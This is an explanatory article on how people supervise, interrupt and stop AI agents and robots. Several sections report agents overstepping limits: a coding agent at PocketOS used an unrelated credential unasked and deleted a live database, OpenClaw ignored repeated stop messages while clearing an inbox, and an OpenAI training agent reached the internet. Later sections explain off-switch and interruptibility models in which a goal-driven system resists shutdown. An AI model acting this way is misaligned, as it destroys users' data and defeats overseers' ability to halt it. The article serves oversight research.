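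Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people can stop approving every step and still oversee the agent.

There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Manual approval is the default setting, so some users may have taken time to find the alternative. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. And people who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the beginning. Separating these possibilities would require data on the same users over time.

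People also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. So perhaps a third of interruptions corrected the content of the work, which would be about 3% of turns for experienced users.

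The agent can also point out a problem before the person notices it. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. This is an advantage of a system that has some grasp of the goal. A script that deletes every backup older than a year will delete the only copy of the 2019 accounts without warning. An agent might first ask whether the user meant to include it, though it may also ask about trivial matters and stay silent about important ones.

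People can also step in less because there is less to fix, in which case they lose nothing. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But the count would also fall if people were missing more errors, so a lower count alone doesn't show which is happening.

### Interruptions per turn and per action

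Evidence from an independent dataset is more mixed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they waited until it had finished and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. They were also similar whether the agent wrote nearly all or none of the code the developer kept. If the simplest version of the out-of-the-loop argument were right, developers who handed over nearly all the writing would have objected less.

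The pushback figure is approximate. A small language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback at all. The category also includes users who changed their minds, which is no fault of the agent. The dataset leaves out sessions whose results the developer abandoned completely, and these presumably contained much frustration.

The two sources report opposite findings on clarifying questions. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked one in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, and were surprised at how far this fell below Anthropic's figures. Differences in what each group counted may explain part of the gap. Baumann's example of a clarification is the agent's use of a dedicated question tool, whereas Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes requests for passwords, test results and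 permission. The users also differed. Whatever the reason for the gap, developers in the open-source sample could not rely on the agent to raise problems. Baumann and colleagues add that agents rarely signal uncertainty, and that users typically discover errors only when they inspect the output.

The rate per turn also leaves out how much happens in a turn. The dataset contains about 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or roughly 8.7 calls per turn. People interrupt 4.5% of turns, which is about one interruption for every 22 turns, or every 190 tool calls. This is approximate because the interruption rate covers only Claude Code, while the totals cover all the agents in the dataset. If agents did twice as much per turn and people still interrupted 4.5% of turns, the rate per tool call would halve, to about one interruption for every 390 calls.

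Experienced and new users may already differ in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's prompt set off about five actions on average, and an expert's about 12. Combining these averages with the interruption rates for new and experienced users gives a rough comparison.

| | Actions per turn | Turns interrupted | Actions per interruption |
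|---|---|---|---|
| Novice or new user | 5 | 5% | 100 |
| Expert or experienced user | 12 | 9% | 133 |

The second group interrupts almost twice as often per turn but about a quarter less often per action. The table is only an illustration, because "novice" and "expert" refer to knowledge of the subject, while "new" and "experienced" refer to time spent with Claude Code. Someone can be an expert in the subject and new to Claude Code, or the reverse.

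The rate per action also may not be the one to worry about. At least 23% of the tool calls in SWE-chat only read or searched files, and few people would want to supervise those. Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Users may be right to focus on the plan, because one change to it can prevent a dozen wrong actions. Developers in SWE-chat seem to have done the same. The step at which Claude Code finishes a plan and prepares to act made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions.

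This strategy tends to miss errors that appear in neither the plan nor the visible result. When Baumann and colleagues grouped prompts by topic, work on user interfaces had one of the two highest rates of pushback, at 74%. Anyone who opens the page can see a misplaced button. Security flaws are harder to notice, and their frequency did vary with the amount of delegation. A scanning program found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 when person and agent had both contributed and 0.12 when the person had written everything. Users pushed back at about the same rate in all three cases, so their objections evidently did not catch the extra flaws. Some of the difference may come from the kind of project people hand over completely, and two of the scanner's rules accounted for almost half of its findings.

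## How much happens before a correction arrives

While a person is noticing an error and deciding what to do about it, the system keeps working. A correction prevents a given harm only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver the correction + time for the system to respond < time from the error to the harm*

Suppose the agent on the shared drive starts working in the wrong folder and deletes one file every 3 seconds. The person takes 150 seconds to notice, 10 to decide what to do and 10 to type a message, and the agent takes another 10 to stop. In those 180 seconds, it deletes 60 more files. An agent that deleted one file per second would delete 180 in the same time.

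A late correction still helps unless all the harm happens at once. If the 60 files go to a recycle bin that keeps them for 30 days, the person still has most of a month to restore them. If the agent deletes them permanently, the correction comes too late for those files but saves the rest of the folder.

Someone who deletes files by hand and reads each name might lose one or two before stopping. When people state a goal instead, a correction tends to take longer because they notice less, and there tends to be less time for it because machines act faster than people. But a system that checks its own work can sometimes catch an error before any person could, and then the person's delays don't matter.

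### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, gave a routine job to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was working in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when a credential didn't match. Without asking, it used an access key it found in an unrelated file to send a command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the command to 24 April.

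Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reports how it ended.

| Time after the command | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds | The live database is gone, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same storage volume |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive publicly on X |
| More than 30 hours | Railway still can't tell him whether it can recover the data |
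| 3 days | Crane announces that Railway has recovered it |

Crane's ten-minute response was quick for a disaster but still far too slow. Even a five-minute deletion would probably have finished before he responded. The agent did the damage with a single wrong command, so there was no later action to prevent. A correction would have been useful earlier, when the agent hit the mismatch and began looking for another key, but Crane would have had to be watching.

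Railway already had a feature that delayed deletions by 48 hours, but commands sent through its programming interface bypassed the delay and ran immediately. After the incident, Railway applied the delay to those commands too, giving people more time to stop a deletion. With that delay, Crane's response after ten minutes would have come in time.

Most of the detail comes from Crane, an angry customer with reason to blame his suppliers, but Railway's own statement confirms that the deletion was immediate and that customers could not undo it. Mistakes people made themselves through the same interface could also be permanent. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway user reported deleting the wrong volume, which held the company's live data, and an employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Choosing each action personally gives little protection when a single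 action can do all the damage. Crane's case differed in that the agent issued a destructive command nobody had asked for, while nobody was watching.

Other fast accidents leave some time to stop the agent. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged case involving Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletions to links that make one folder appear inside another. If the agent deleted files at a steady rate, about 466 a second, stopping it after 20 seconds would have saved about four-fifths of them. Counting the agent's actions can also understate the damage, since one command can delete thousands of files.

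### Moving and waiting

Radio signals take about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return. An operator on earth who steers a robot arm there by hand sees the result of each movement that much later. If they keep adjusting in the meantime, they respond to an old picture and may correct the same error twice.

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators solved this problem without any instruction. They made a movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy worked, and it was regular enough that Ferrell could accurately predict completion times under delay from trials without any. In simplified form:

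*completion time = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)*

With a delay of 3 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, each wait lasts 3.2 seconds. A job that would take 20 seconds without delay, but now requires eight waits, takes 20 + 8 × 3.2 = 45.6 seconds. Each further correction adds 3.2 seconds, however small the movement. The waits accumulate where the work needs precision, such as lining up a block with a hole.

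People can avoid waiting only by accepting more errors. In a telesurgery experiment, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants who had to follow a path began alternating between moving and pausing once the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. They stayed accurate but took longer. When the researchers set a pace that left no time to pause, accuracy fell substantially beyond that delay, and some participants could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

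The surroundings can also limit the time available for a correction. A tool that slips from a gripper one metre above the lunar surface lands in about 1.1 seconds. The image takes 1.3 seconds to reach the earth, so no operator there could save the tool. A computer beside the manipulator could tighten the grip within milliseconds. For this reason, Ferrell and Sheridan concluded in 1967 that operators should send goals and leave quick corrections to a local machine. In McCandlish's experiment, the automatic routines spared one operator about eight commands per run, which would save up to 100 seconds of waiting at a delay of 12.8 seconds.

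When there is a delay, action-level control is clearly worse for correction. A person steering by hand corrects every error late, while a person who sends goals is late only for errors the machine can't detect or fix itself.

Moving and waiting does have one safety advantage. The machine stands still while the person looks, so a wrong movement can't lead to a second one before the picture arrives. A manipulator told to collect the wrong rock keeps going through the delay and however long the operator takes to notice. Short goals, such as McCandlish's routine for grasping and lifting a block, limit how far the manipulator can get.

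### Movements the robot has already chosen

Robots that take instructions in everyday language respond to new ones with a delay, even when the operator is in the same room. A vision-language-action model is too slow to compute each small movement separately, so it predicts a block of them at once, which roboticists call action chunking. The robot usually carries out part of a block, then pauses while the model processes new camera input and computes the next one. A new instruction has no effect until the model starts a new block.

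*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives timings for a two-armed robot. Its model predicted 50 movements of 20 milliseconds each, or one second of motion. In the standard arrangement, the robot executed 25 of them, which took half a second, and then paused. Computing a new block of movements and sending it over a local network took about 0.09 seconds. The researchers also added delays of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds to imitate a larger model or a distant server. These timings imply the following waits for an instruction that arrives at a random moment.

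| Time to compute and send a block | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.19 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 0.29 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

The longest wait occurs when the instruction arrives just after a computation has started. Someone steering the same arm directly could give it a new movement every 0.02 seconds. An arm travelling at half a metre per second covers 35 centimetres in 0.7 seconds, which is enough to knock over a glass or hit a hand. For slower kinds of harm, such as folding the wrong shirt, the wait matters little compared with the time a person needs to notice the mistake. An emergency stop can also act on the motors without waiting for the model.

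Shorter blocks would let the robot respond sooner, but the model may plan a different way of doing the task with each new observation. One block might take the arm above an obstacle and the next below it, so frequent switching makes the arm jerk. Real-time chunking, a method from Black and colleagues, computes the next block while the robot is still executing the current one. It freezes the movements the robot will make before the new block is ready, then fills in the rest so that the two join smoothly. Over six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and making a bed, the robot worked just as fast with added delays as without them, while with the standard arrangement it slowed down steadily.

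A robot that moves smoothly can still be slow to respond to a person. The frozen movements still last about 0.12 seconds, or 0.32 with the largest added delay. The method also pulls later movements in the block towards the old plan, with less force the later they come. This prevents jerks, but it probably makes the robot adopt a new instruction more gradually. Black and colleagues tested how well the robot completed fixed tasks, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

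Later work has addressed both halves of the problem. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) deals with the mismatch that arises when a new block arrives while the robot is still executing old movements. *FutureRTC* (2026) addresses a similar gap between the model's observation and the robot's action, and predicts that delays will grow as models get larger and run on remote computers. *FASTER* (2026) argues that earlier methods focused on smoothness and neglected reaction, and reports significantly better reactions on real robots. *RAVEL* (2026) tries to shorten the wait for the first new movement by continually refining pending movements. This delay therefore looks like a limitation of current designs that engineers are reducing, though no one is making comparable progress on the person's share of the delay.

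### One person, several agents

Goal-level commands free people's attention, and many people spend it on supervising another system. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, proposed a way to estimate how many systems one person can manage. Neglect time is how long a system can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then has to spend on it before leaving it again. The number of systems, or fan-out, is

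*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

A joystick-driven arm has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one. For coding agents, Chen and colleagues report averages of 12.5 minutes of the person's time and 15.4 minutes of the agent's, which gives a rough fan-out of 15.4 ÷ 12.5 + 1, or about 2.2 agents. Experienced users of current agents can presumably manage more than the students in that experiment.

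The formula assumes that the person turns to each system the moment it needs them. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in a 2008 study of people supervising simulated drones, added three kinds of waiting time:

- The person needs time to remember what the system was doing.
- The system waits in a queue while the person deals with another.
- The system needs attention and the person doesn't realise it.

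These waits lowered the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and the third kind contributed most. Even when the drones were highly automated and the person handled only exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

If each coding agent can work for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a programmer's time, the original formula gives 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 agents. If the programmer typically takes two minutes to notice that an agent has finished and another minute to recall what it was doing, the agent waits 3 minutes. Adding this wait to the interaction time lowers the result to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3 agents.

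Even three agents may be too many for good correction, because fan-out measures how much work gets done. An agent that has finished or stopped to ask a question loses only time while it waits, but one that has misunderstood its task keeps working. If it goes wrong just after the programmer turns away, it can run for the full 12 minutes. At one action every 3 seconds, that is 240 actions, four times as many as on the shared drive. A programmer who supervises as many agents as the formula allows also has no time to check on one that hasn't asked for anything. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' opening study, the people who overlooked the estimated aquarium price were running three tasks at once, which may be part of why they missed it.

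### Longer tasks

Neglect time is likely to grow, because agents can complete longer tasks than before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon for largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

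That week is how long a skilled person would work on the task, and the agent usually runs for much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours, and would do 15 minutes of human work in the three minutes between an error and a halt. A longer horizon mainly gives people a reason to leave the agent alone for longer, and does not by itself increase the number of actions the agent takes in those three minutes.

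The trend is more certain than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to how long people should leave an agent unsupervised. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Failures may be partly predictable, though. On tasks close to the horizon of GPT-5, a model from 2025, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. People who learn which tasks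 an agent does reliably can focus their supervision on the others.

Longer horizons may not let one person supervise more agents, either. METR (2026) warned that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so that each intervention takes more work. If the programmer's agents could run for 24 minutes instead of 12 but then needed 6 minutes of attention instead of 3, the programmer could still supervise only five agents under the original formula. But the longest run without correction would double from 240 actions to 480.

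## Stopping a system in the middle of a task

Stopping a system requires less of a person than any other correction, because they don't have to know what the system should do instead. But when people have given a job to an agent, they need a stop command that reaches everything working on it, and somebody has to decide what happens to any half-finished action.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts these choices into three stop categories. The standard doesn't cover AI agents, but each category has a rough equivalent for them.

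| Category | What the machine does | Equivalent for an agent | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its motors at once | Killing: the operating system ends the agent's processes | The agent vanishes halfway through moving a folder |
| 1 | Halts under control, then loses power | Winding down: the agent completes or tidies up its current action, then exits | The agent finishes the folder, records what it moved and exits |
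| 2 | Halts under control and keeps power | Pausing: the agent starts nothing new but can continue later | The agent waits with its list of remaining files |

The standard allows an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1 but not category 2, because category 2 leaves the power on and the machine can start moving again. A paused agent can likewise start acting again.

Some toolkits for building agents already offer this choice. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three ways to cancel: immediately, after the model's current reply, or after the current tool calls. If the agent takes too long to reach the chosen point, the toolkit cancels it immediately. Restate's *a remote control for your agents* also distinguishes cancelling a run, which ends it for good, from pausing it, which lets it continue once someone has fixed the problem.

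Whether an agent should stop immediately or finish first depends on what it is doing. If it is moving the video archive to another disk, stopping it immediately may leave the archive split between the two disks, so it is safer to let it finish. If it is deleting the archive, letting it finish is the worst option. A single "Stop" button doesn't let the person choose between the two. The choice matters less when people request one small action at a time, since there is rarely much left to finish.

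### Robots that need power to stand

Cutting the power is usually a safe way to stop a robot arm bolted to the floor, because springs close the brakes in its joints. A humanoid robot that balances on two legs stays upright only while its motors keep making small adjustments. Without power, it falls, and the person who pressed the stop button may well be standing next to it. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 600 joules as it falls, roughly as much as a 20 kg suitcase dropped from three metres.

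The other two categories also have problems. In a category 2 stop, the robot stands still and keeps balancing, but anyone who approaches then depends on software that may have caused the trouble. In a category 1 stop, the robot crouches or sits before switching off. That takes time, and it won't work if the fault is in the balance controller or the robot is halfway up a staircase.

Safety standards for industrial robots were developed around arms on fixed bases, so they offer little help with stopping a robot that has to balance. A working group at ISO, the international standards body, is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It was still a working draft in 2025, and ISO standards usually take around three years, so a finished version in 2026 would be early. An IEEE study group on humanoids also reported in 2025 and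 named stability as one of the main gaps in existing standards. Until a standard exists, keeping people away from a humanoid is easier to justify than relying on its stop button to protect them.

Goal-level commands do not cause this problem. Someone steering the same robot with a joystick would also leave the balancing to software, and cutting the power would still make it fall.

### When cancelling doesn't end the work

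An agent's work is often spread across several programs. The main program gets each next step from a model and runs the tools the model chooses. It may also have started sub-agents, which each handle part of the job, and background processes, which keep running independently. It may have sent requests to other companies' computers. A cancel button may stop only the main program.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. When someone pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion in all three trials. This is arguably worse than a slow stop with an accurate report, because a person who believes the work has ended has no reason to try anything else to stop it.

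Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, looked for the same fault in six widely used frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The tests were tiny programs with no AI model in them, so the results depended only on the frameworks. In every framework, Khan found a set-up in which the program reported a cancellation but the tool's action still took effect afterwards.

The usual cause is that frameworks often run a slow tool on a separate thread, alongside the main program. Cancelling stops the main program from waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. In Python, tools written as asynchronous functions, which regularly hand control back to the main program, stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In the JavaScript framework, even asynchronous tools did not stop properly. The person pressing the button normally can't tell which kind of tool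 the agent is using.

Khan ranks this fault below some others because it affects only the action already under way. That is reasonable for most actions, but at PocketOS a single action deleted the whole database.

Incomplete cancellation is often a documented limit, as a survey in *Airlock* (2026) makes clear.

| System | What its cancel command does |
|---|---|
| A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks | Tries to cancel one task, without guaranteeing success; has no command to cancel them all |
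| MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools | Sends a request that the receiving side may ignore |
| AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework | Cancels asynchronous tools and ends running code, but lets other tools finish |
| CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents | Has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and repetitions |

The first two limits are hard to avoid, because a protocol can't force another company's server to stop. Even when a framework controls both ends, its cancel signal may not reach every tool. *Agentao* (2026) describes a framework in which users can cancel a turn, a single tool call or a sub-agent's task, but the signal reaches only tools that support it.

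Clearer reporting of whether a stop has taken effect would help. The documentation for tRPC-Agent-Go, another framework, warns that a successful reply to a remote cancel request means only that the signal arrived. The IETF draft standard *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026) treats it as a security problem when systems use the same label for a stop request that was sent, one that arrived and one that took effect.

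Pausing an agent for approval can leave a similar gap. Five of Khan's six frameworks can ask a person before an action, but in all five the request held up only that action. Another action from the same step could run while the person was still deciding. If an agent asks to delete a colleague's folder and, in the same step, emails the colleague to say that the folder is gone, refusing the deletion won't recall the email. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on the LangGraph framework, all 577 actions that shared a step with an approval request ran during the pause, and a faster response from the person would not have stopped them. None of the 694 actions that came later or depended on the approval ran during the pause.

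This gap seems to occur only rarely in ordinary use. Khan wrote ten tasks to make it possible. On those tasks, GPT-4o put an action needing approval in the same step as another action 14% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time. The other actions only read information. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the gap did not appear.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action with an outside effect must pass through. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate blocks any further actions from that run. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop an action that can bypass it.

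Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti propose a shutdown sequence, which AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) summarises:

1. Withdraw authorisation from the whole tree of tasks.
2. Cancel the main agent.
3. Cancel its sub-agents.
4. Block further changes to storage.
5. Collect evidence that everything has ended.

Starting with authorisation seems sensible, because a sub-agent that misses the cancellation can then do less harm. AI in Testing Daily also suggests a simple check in which developers give an agent a change to a test database that takes three seconds, cancel it after one second, and watch the database for another four to see whether the change still goes through.

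People who type commands can also leave a process running after they close the window, but they chose the command, so they have a better idea of what to look for. Someone who stated only a goal may not know that the agent started a background process.

### Four messages to OpenClaw

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. It ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it messages from her phone. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

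The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary to save space. According to her posts, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, the summary left out her instruction to wait.

Her screenshots show that at 6:00 pm, when the agent was already running commands to clear the inbox, she asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She ran to the Mac mini. In a later message to the agent, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she said it stopped only when she killed all the processes there.

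OpenClaw had a stop command. In Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers point out that a plain "stop" would have ended the run. A test version numbered 24 February, the day after Willison's post, added more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that", according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but the match with her messages is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists the wording of her other message too.

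So the program probably treated all three messages as ordinary conversation. By default, the current version does not end a run when it receives an ordinary message, but uses the message to guide the run the next time it calls the model. If the February version worked similarly, the model had to read each message, interpret it and decide to stop.

The stop control existed, but Yue couldn't use it in practice without knowing the right words. Adding phrases helps, but no list can cover everything an alarmed person might type. Looser matching would cause other errors, such as stopping when someone types "don't stop until you finish". A visible button would avoid both problems, but it might not stop everything, because OpenClaw's users have to stop background processes with a separate command.

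The order of events is well documented, but the damage is less certain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails, while the agent wrote afterwards that it had trashed or archived hundreds. It also wrote that it remembered Yue's instruction and had violated it, which doesn't fit her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction. But the agent's account is weak evidence, because a model can agree with an accusation without any record of what was in its context at the time.

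The stop that worked was a category 0 stop. It worked because it didn't depend on the agent reading anything, but it required Yue to be near the computer.

### Two and a half hours at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar delay on a larger scale on 20 September 2026, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet. Stan (2026) gives the times from the company's incident report in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

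| Time after the problem began | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A member of staff acknowledges it |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff end the training run by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. People noticed fairly quickly, and about nine-tenths of the total time passed after somebody acknowledged the alert. The published times don't separate how long staff took to decide from how long they took to stop the run.

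In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system, also called Control Room, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause one of the company's research jobs. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a monitoring system that can itself order stops sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, Control Room checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay occurs because stored permissions take time to update, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

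If an agent takes one action every three seconds, it can take about 12 actions in 35 seconds and 3,000 in two and a half hours. This comparison overstates the new system's advantage because the two and a half hours include the time taken to decide to stop, while the 35 seconds start after that decision. Refusing further output prevents new decisions but, as described, does not end a command the agent has already started.

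If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests by default, much as the brakes on a robot arm close when the power fails. A fault can therefore interrupt a great deal of harmless research, which OpenAI evidently considers acceptable.

### Why a goal can count against being stopped

In the cases so far, the stop command failed to reach the system or the system didn't recognise it. A system that pursues a goal can also have a reason to avoid a stop command it understands, since it usually can't reach the goal once it is off.

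*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can go ahead, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who then either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it isn't sure whether the human wants this action.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that being off is worth 0. Going ahead is worth

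*0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2*

A human who always judges correctly would allow the good act and prevent the bad one, so deferring is worth

*0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6*

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, they sometimes block a good act and sometimes allow a bad one, and deferring is worth

*0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e*

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. With these payoffs, the threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the act, as long as it thinks the act is more likely good than bad. The robot therefore gains from deferring to someone only if that person errs less often than the robot expects to.

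| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Value of going ahead | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never pays |

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human, and expects to do worse by deferring to one who makes mistakes. Whether a system has reason to accept a stop therefore depends on how it treats the goal it was given. An agent that takes "free 50 GB" as a complete account of what the user wants has no reason to welcome a stop at 20 GB, while one that takes it as evidence of what the user wants can learn from the stop that it has missed something.

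Uncertainty is a fragile safeguard, though. A robot can be 99% confident and wrong, and it would then disregard people when they most need to stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) similarly shows that a system with mistaken assumptions about human values may ignore a shutdown command. Under the game's logic, a robot should also overrule people who err often, which few of them would accept. These are good reasons to want a stop that works whatever the system has calculated. Today's agents don't explicitly calculate expected values, so the game shows what incentive a goal can create but is no basis for predicting how a particular model will behave.

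A system that learns from experience could also learn to avoid interruption without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but when it rains the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Suppose fetching earns 10 points a day, sorting earns 6, and it rains on half the days. If an interrupted day earns nothing, fetching averages 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors even when it is dry.

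Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from learning what would be best without them. They proved that one standard method, Q-learning, has this property under certain conditions, such as interruptions that leave the robot enough chances to explore. Another method, Sarsa, does not have it but gains it after a small change. The difference lies in how each method values a move:

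- Q-learning counts the best action available next, so being carried indoors doesn't lower the value of having gone outside.
- Sarsa counts the action that actually comes next, including one the operator forces.

This useful but narrow result shows that some learners don't acquire a bias against interruption. It leaves open whether the stop command works and whether a system that understands its situation would resist. The result for Q-learning also doesn't carry over directly to language-model agents, because developers mostly train them with methods that learn from the actions actually taken. Researchers now test agents' behaviour directly by telling them to stop in the middle of a task and recording whether they take further actions, as in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026).

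### What laws and companies require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing a system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", as quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026). The system must then halt in a safe state, which suits the balancing robot because it doesn't require cutting the power. But the article sets no time limit and doesn't mention sub-agents or requests already sent. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that tidies a shared drive would not normally qualify.

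The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, addresses the model's behaviour more than its controls. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft ranks human control above finishing the task. This avoids the weakness in the off-switch game, because a model that followed the draft would accept a stop even when certain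 that its goal was right. Training may not reliably produce such a model, however. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Stan reports that two bills in the US Congress would give different people the power to stop an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave that power with the companies. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because a large model may run in data centres around the world, some of them outside its developer's control.

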